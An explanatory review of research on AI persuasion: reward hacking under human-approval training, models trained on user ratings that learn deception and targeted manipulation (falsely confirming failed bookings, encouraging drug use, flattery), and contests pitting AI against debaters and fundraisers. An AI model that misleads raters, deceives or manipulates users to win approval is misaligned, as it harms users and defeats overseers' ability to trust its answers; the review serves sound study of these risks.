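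Even an accurate forecast would apply only to people who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think the need for people to take part willingly may limit the practical impact more than any feature of the models, because in everyday life people may be least willing to have the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best.

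## Persuasion as a by-product of training on human approval

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an earlier one, but the cause is not public. Training on human approval is one possible cause, because people tend to approve of answers that convince them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this training makes language models more persuasive.

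### How approval can reward a convincing wrong answer

The problem arises when raters can't fully check an answer:

1. Developers want correct answers, but establishing what is correct can take an expert hours.
2. They therefore ask raters with limited time, who approve of answers that look correct to them.
3. They train a reward model to predict this approval, so it inherits the raters' mistakes.
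4. They train the language model to raise the reward model's score. Anything that makes an answer look correct will raise it, whether or not the answer is correct.

Suppose a 60-page survey recommends repairing a bridge, and a council asks a model whether it does. Answer A hesitantly says yes, while answer B confidently says that no repairs are needed. One rater in five finds the right page and approves only a correct answer. The others judge answers by how convincing they sound.

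| Answer | Approval among the 20% who check | Approval among the 80% who don't | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, hesitant | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| B: wrong, confident | 0% | 80% | 64% |
| C: correct, confident | 100% | 80% | 84% |

If the reward equals overall approval, B earns 0.64 and A earns 0.60, so training favours the wrong answer. Let c be the share of raters who check, and let a and b be the approval rates for A and B among those who don't. The wrong answer earns more when:

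(1 − c) × (b − a) > c

With these numbers, that happens whenever fewer than about 23% of raters check.

Answer C gets the most approval, so training doesn't favour errors as such. A hesitant wrong answer would get 40% approval. Making it correct adds 20 points and making it confident adds 24, so training rewards a model for learning both if it can. But if the task is too hard, or the model lacks the information to answer it, the model can gain approval only by sounding confident, and approval can rise while accuracy stays the same.

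### The first direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, a coding model of about the same size wrote Python programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

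The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they used an automatic score designed to resemble people's quick checks. They then used 250 questions per task to compare each language model before and after training with these rewards.

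| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic score | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from the model failing on different questions. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

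Wen and colleagues argue that this result was unintended. They had not prompted the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or designed a reward to encourage deception. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

These figures measure what people came to believe, although they aren't persuasive effects on the 0 to 100 scale. The reading task required the model to argue for its answer, so an evaluator who approved had, in effect, found the argument convincing. That makes the task a more favourable setting for persuasion than most requests in ordinary approval training, such as rewriting an email.

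### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. In the reading task, the model saw only the beginning of each story during training. Nearly nine in ten of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward model didn't see the story at all. In the bridge example, this would mean that no raters check and the model can't read the survey, so sounding convincing would be almost the only way to earn more reward.

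When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompt.

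The replication covers one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model, and does not repeat the test on people. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly could still have become better at defending its wrong answers. The replicators also found that the programming model received incomplete problem descriptions about a third of the time, but they did not test whether this affected the results.

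Wen and colleagues replied that much training software shortens long inputs and that real raters often lack time to read long documents. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The point about raters is fair, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid.

The human results still show that these models became better at getting people to accept wrong answers. But the reward in the reading task could measure little besides how convincing an argument sounded, so the task was closer to training for persuasion than ordinary approval training is. Whether the effect holds in newer models is unclear. The rerun with Llama 3.1 is evidence against this, but no published study appears to have repeated the human test with a model from 2025 or 2026.

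### Training on users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had earlier co-led an experiment on a different source of approval, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to get good ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. It learned different harmful behaviours in four settings:

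- When a travel booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or discouraged them from travelling.
- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it made them more likely to do it.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The goal in all four settings was a good rating, and persuasion was not an explicit part of it. But the third setting rewarded persuasion indirectly, because the researchers had arranged for users who chose the harmful action to have a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Discouraging someone from travelling also counts as persuasion, but agreeing with a user's politics is flattery.

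The model could also learn to treat users differently. In the setting where users wanted to do something harmful, it learned to encourage those who would reward encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It still gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

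Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on average. Williams and colleagues tested no real users and cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support, so that study's flaws also weaken their case.

### Flattery and persuasion

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The paper also describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs. Training on those preferences can therefore teach a model to agree with people at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy.

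A flatterer adopts the user's position, while a persuader moves the user towards a different one. Suppose two people rate their agreement with free public transport at 30 and 70. A flattering chatbot agrees with both, and their ratings move to 20 and 80. The mean is still 50, so the persuasive effect, measured as the change in the mean, is zero. If a chatbot argued for free transport and raised both ratings by 10 points, the effect would be 10.

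Flattery could make a model less persuasive, since persuading an opponent requires some disagreement, or more persuasive, if people trust a chatbot more after it praises them. The withdrawn update is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o had become more persuasive. The version that Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive dates from March, before the update.

### Training to win sales and votes

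Some developers may want a model to influence people's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 (about 8 billion parameters each), to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages. The simpler of two methods trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

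The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference between the trained model's messages and the original model's. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading content.

| Goal | Model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages, before | Misleading messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
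| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading content became more common after training in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation. The share of campaign statements with populist language rose from 26.7 to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0% for Llama.

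The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which make the side effects look larger. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three or four more misleading pitches. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose substantially in both relative and absolute terms, and its rate almost tripled.

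El and Zou tested one of the gains on people. They asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is very close to the simulated result and unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't show that people would buy more, and El and Zou did not test the campaign statements or social media posts on people.

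Winning sales and votes involves persuasion, so the higher win rates aren't a by-product. Engagement is less clear, because people may prefer a post that doesn't change their mind about anything. The unintended result is the increase in misleading content. The study shows that training a model for persuasion may also increase deception, which is different from persuasive ability appearing without training.

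### Do models shift opinions when nobody asks them to?

Most persuasion experiments tell a model to persuade someone. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out that researchers know little about the persuasive techniques models use in everyday conversations. A model might influence people simply by expressing a political view when they ask about an issue.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They measured the political leanings of 43 models by asking them about bills, court cases and survey questions. They then selected some of the most conservative and most liberal models on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). The 1,523 American participants chose whether to support or oppose one policy proposal on each topic. For each proposal, they either talked with a model for three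 minutes before choosing or chose without a conversation.

In the steered conversations, the model had a hidden prompt to argue for one side. In the unsteered ones, the prompt was only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Across both kinds, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. The estimated effect was −0.2 points in the unsteered conversations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 10.6 points higher in the steered ones.

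The pooled figure is a poor guide to everyday use because it depends on what fraction of the conversations were steered. If about a third were steered and moved people by 10.4 points, and the rest moved them by −0.2, the average would be about 3.5. A larger fraction would have made the same models seem more persuasive. These figures are changes in the share of people who took a side, not in mean agreement.

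Aldahoul and colleagues also estimated the unsteered effect as an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.17. The paper's other results suggest that this interval corresponds to about −1.7 to +1.4 percentage points. The study therefore rules out an effect of about 4 points on the same scale, which the researchers had defined in advance as the smallest that mattered, but not an effect of one point. Three minutes is also short, and small shifts could add up if people return to the same chatbot every day.

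In three model families, the pre-trained versions mostly answered survey questions from near the political centre, while the post-trained versions answered much like strong Democrats. Post-training can therefore change the positions a model expresses, but a model that expresses a position in a survey doesn't necessarily argue for it in conversation. The researchers also put 1,019 real political questions from ChatGPT users to five newer models and had three other models judge the answers. On the 883 questions for which all three judges gave valid judgements, they rated most of the answers neutral. That neutrality may be why the unsteered conversations had no detectable effect.

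Further training can make a model more likely to try to persuade people without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), which uses "emergent" to mean unprompted, compared two ways of giving a model certain personality traits. Fine-tuning the model to show the traits made it more likely to try to persuade, but adjusting its internal activity while it ran did not reliably do so. Fine-tuning on persuasive text about harmless topics could also make a model more likely to try to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones.

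### A new ability or a changed tendency

If a chatbot starts telling users that their bookings succeeded when they failed, its behaviour has changed, but it has probably not learned a new skill, since any model that can write "Your flight is booked" could have done this before. Its persuasive ability would have improved if it succeeded more often at the same persuasive task after training.

Wen and colleagues' study comes closest to showing that a model can gain persuasive ability without anyone intending it. Their models had to defend an answer both before and after training, and people accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. But flaws in the training make the study weak evidence about the usual way of training a model on human approval. El and Zou also show a gain in persuasive ability, which they confirmed with people for sales pitches, but they had trained their models to persuade.

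The other results mostly concern tendencies, meaning what a model does by default. These include the excessive agreement in GPT-4o, the unprompted persuasion in *Emergent Persuasion*, and most of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues found. Their model's influence on undecided users might also reflect some gain in skill, but it is hard to tell because they did not ask the original model to try to influence the same users. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable influence unless a prompt told the model to take a side.

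Hackenburg and colleagues tested the two versions of GPT-4o on thousands of people. Their results are better evidence of a gain in persuasive ability than any of these, but they don't show whether OpenAI intended the gain.

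## AI against debaters and professional fundraisers

Most of the conversation experiments compare models with one another, so they don't show how a model would do against a skilled person. Several groups have tested this by giving people and AI systems the same persuasive task. The early contests ended in ties or narrow wins for AI, but in the largest one, in 2026, AI beat champion debaters by a wide margin.

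### Early contests with ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 ten-minute online debates with 900 people for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

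When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. The study's best-known figure, 64.4%, expresses the same result as a probability (1.81/2.81). It is the chance that a GPT-4 debate is more persuasive than a human one, given that the two differ in persuasiveness, and not the share of opponents GPT-4 won over.

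Without personal information, GPT-4 had no significant lead. Its estimated odds were 22% higher, with an interval from 16% lower to 77% higher. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error, and the corrected p-value is 0.07. The study therefore doesn't establish that personalisation helped. The study also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages, so the human debaters wrote more.

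*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. On each question, Claude or another participant tried to talk them into an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human.

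People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so they would have agreed with about 70% of the correct assignments and 30% of the wrong ones. A persuader with no influence would therefore score about 50%. Claude scored about 17.5 percentage points above that, and the human persuaders about 10.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall lead over the same human persuaders was not significant. The human persuaders were also not very demanding opponents, writing an average of 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70.

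### A chatbot against a video

A 2026 study by researchers at Yale found chatbots and a human video equally persuasive. Press reports such as Metro's *Onderzoek* wrongly credit the study to the University of Cambridge; Cambridge University Press publishes the journal in which it appeared. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had released the study as a preprint, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

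In the first experiment, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements were ahead by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, but the share of people who supported the policy did not differ.

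In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots were clearly more persuasive than a campaign video. The researchers attribute this to more capable models, but the prompts had also changed. The earlier prompts told the chatbot to use simple language, listen actively and build rapport, while the later ones either included no advice on method or called for facts and evidence. The chatbot's side of a typical conversation also grew from fewer than 300 words to 614. Longer and more factual conversations could explain part of the gain.

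In both studies, the human side was a recording that couldn't answer a viewer's objections. The results show how a chatbot compares with an advertisement, which a campaign may want to know, but not how it compares with a person in conversation.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents. In four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement with the position before and after. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated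 to politics.

The AI systems were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British study. The table shows the persuasive effect of each group of people and AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
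| Tournament winners | 87 | Best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, worked under favourable conditions. They chose the ten issues by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

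For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk with it, read its prompt, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

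The 4.6-point lead in the table pools three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead uses only the experiment with the coached debaters. Calculated the second way, AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

No individual was clearly better than AI either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's. Most people had between about 8 and 25 conversations, too few for a precise individual score, so the researchers used a method that pulls each estimate towards the group average. This could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

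### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). These figures come from the revised paper and replace those in press reports from June 2026. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with AI, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

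The canvassers were raising money for a cause their firm knew well, but they had to do it in writing, and canvassers normally talk to people in person. Claude also had a prompt chosen for this task. Earlier research had found that conversations full of political facts were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment, and the experiment can't show whether AI would have the same advantage in raising monthly donations.

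### Slowing AI down to human speed

The AI could write far more in a conversation than the debaters could. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation | Effect relative to unrestricted AI (points) |
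|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | About 3 | −6.0 |

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions of the AI, which used the same kind of prompt and held conversations with the same number of turns. This is good evidence that the unrestricted AI outperformed the coached debaters mostly or entirely because it wrote more and wrote faster.

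The researchers also argue that the lead comes from the number of fact-checkable claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and people. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than word count did.

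This evidence is weaker because the study, like the 2025 one, did not randomly assign the number of claims. Restricting the AI changed the delay, length and content of its replies all at once. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but also 6 to 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was. A high R² across 13 group averages is also weak evidence about single conversations, since averaging removes most of the differences between people.

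The claim counts in the table fit the explanation only partly. The paper reports that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 5. The restriction cut AI's claims to a third and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI but were just as persuasive. They must have compensated in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or responding more closely to what the other person said. A cleaner test would fix the length and delay of AI's messages and vary only the number of claims.

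Speed could also matter because it reveals that the partner is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked with a language model but some people believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. The restricted AI seemed more human to participants, by 7.5 points, so they may have resisted it more. However, Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI.

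If output is the main cause, AI's lead over experts depends largely on general abilities. To write 300 relevant words on farm subsidies almost instantly, a model has to recall facts and state them clearly. Pre-training and ordinary post-training develop both skills for every kind of task. The lead doesn't seem to require any special persuasive technique, although matching elite debaters with messages of the same length is itself a high standard. We can't tell from the experiment whether general training was enough to reach that standard, because the companies may also have trained their models in ways that improve persuasion.

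Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude's advantage came instead from using words that express extreme confidence, such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Accuracy doesn't explain the lead either. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

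### "Better than humans" as a threshold

Persuasive effect can rise by any amount, but a comparison with people usually ends in one of three verdicts: AI is worse, there is no significant difference, or AI is better. Suppose people achieve an effect of 8 points and four successive models improve by 2 points each time. If a difference has to exceed 1.5 points to be statistically significant, the reports would look like this:

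| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Difference from people | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −3 | People are more persuasive |
| Second | 7 | −1 | No significant difference |
| Third | 9 | +1 | No significant difference |
| Fourth | 11 | +3 | AI is more persuasive |

The models improved by the same amount each time, but the last column alone makes it look as if nothing changed between the second and third models and AI then suddenly overtook people. Exact-match scoring similarly made gradual progress in GPT-3's arithmetic look like a jump.

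The point at which a model reaches "human-level persuasion" also depends on which humans it is compared with. A model that moved people by 7 points would beat the random laypeople in the 2026 study, roughly tie with the canvassers and trail the debaters. The rules of the contest matter too, since the same commercial models beat the coached debaters with long messages and tied with them with short ones.

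A report can also appear well after the change it describes. In the 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of about 15 points with the information prompt. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the debaters' 8.3, because the issues and control groups differed. But it suggests that AI may already have been more persuasive than elite debaters about a year before anyone published the contest results.

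The 2026 study applies a second threshold when it counts converts. Among people who opposed the assigned position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the different groups of people. This gap looks much bigger than the 4 to 8 point difference in mean agreement, although both come from the same conversations.

To see why, suppose five opponents rate their agreement at 48, 44, 40, 30 and 10, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If a debater moves each of them by 8 points, two of the five become supporters, or 40%. If AI moves each by 12 points, the person who started at 40 also becomes a supporter, and the share rises by 20 percentage points to 60%. If that person had started at 30 instead, the extra 4 points of persuasion would have added no supporters.

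The share of converts is useful for studying a vote, where people have to choose a side, but it depends on how many people start near the middle, so it is a poor measure of how much more skilful one persuader is than another. Some of the gap in the 2026 study is also real variation in the effect. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high, perhaps because the second group had less room to move.

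### Whether this is an emergent ability

The contests show that current AI systems can be more persuasive in writing than experts, but they don't show that the ability emerged in any of the stronger senses of the word.

These comparisons can't show that persuasive ability appeared sharply with scale, because the four companies that made the models have not disclosed the models' sizes, and the models also differ in training data and post-training. Testing for a sharp increase would require something like the ten identically tuned open models from the 2025 study, each run against the same debaters. Even then, the size at which a model first beat the debaters would be little evidence of a sharp increase unless the persuasive effect itself jumped at that size.

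These results also don't show that AI's persuasive ability was unpredictable. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post gave no date or method, so it isn't a forecast like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4's coding score. The increase in persuasiveness with compute in the 2025 study would have been a better basis for such a forecast.

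It is also unknown whether the models were trained to persuade, because their post-training is private. It may have included training on human approval, persuasive writing tasks or both. Prompting isn't training, but the researchers picked the information prompt because an earlier experiment had measured how far it changed people's minds. The contest therefore tested commercial models combined with a strategy selected for persuasion. A test of untrained ability would use a model with a known training history and a prompt that hadn't been selected for persuasion.

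### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect disappeared within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

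Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The researchers had not preregistered either follow-up.

Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the effect remained. In the Yale study, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Together, these figures suggest that the effect declines steeply over the first months and leaves a small remainder, though they can't be treated as points on a single curve because the issues and models differed.

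Although small, a lasting shift of 2 points makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Its importance depends on whether people have such conversations repeatedly. The effects of several conversations might add up, or people might become more resistant, as they did when Claude argued for wrong answers in the quiz. Nobody has tested this over months with political arguments.

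### Reaching people outside an experiment

The participants were online volunteers paid about £12 an hour. They agreed to the conversation in advance and had to stay for at least two turns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure. That research leaves out whether people consider AI contact from a campaign legitimate.

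Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments in *Nature*, makes a similar point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). If an advertisement reached 2 million people and persuaded one in 200, it would gain 10,000 supporters. A chatbot that talked with 20,000 people and persuaded one in ten would gain only 2,000, despite being 20 times as persuasive per person.

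Chen and colleagues estimated that, accounting for exposure, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They don't think the lower cost is a large threat yet, because a campaign can easily buy more advertising but can't as easily bring millions of voters into conversation with a chatbot. The estimates are for Claude models that were only about as persuasive as an advertisement. A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost per voter, but it would still be difficult to find people to talk to it.

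The contests also cover only written conversations between strangers. A canvasser's voice, face or reputation might help in person, and no persuader in these experiments had the kind of relationship a friend or doctor has. The evidence on voice and video is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, so speaking might not restore the human advantage. But speech would limit how many facts AI could deliver, since people listen more slowly than a model can write.

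Written conversation is nevertheless common in politics. Campaigns in the United States send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly already use AI to reply. Hundreds of millions of people also talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs such a chatbot already has its users' attention, so if the company instructed the chatbot to take a side, the obstacle Simon describes would be much smaller.
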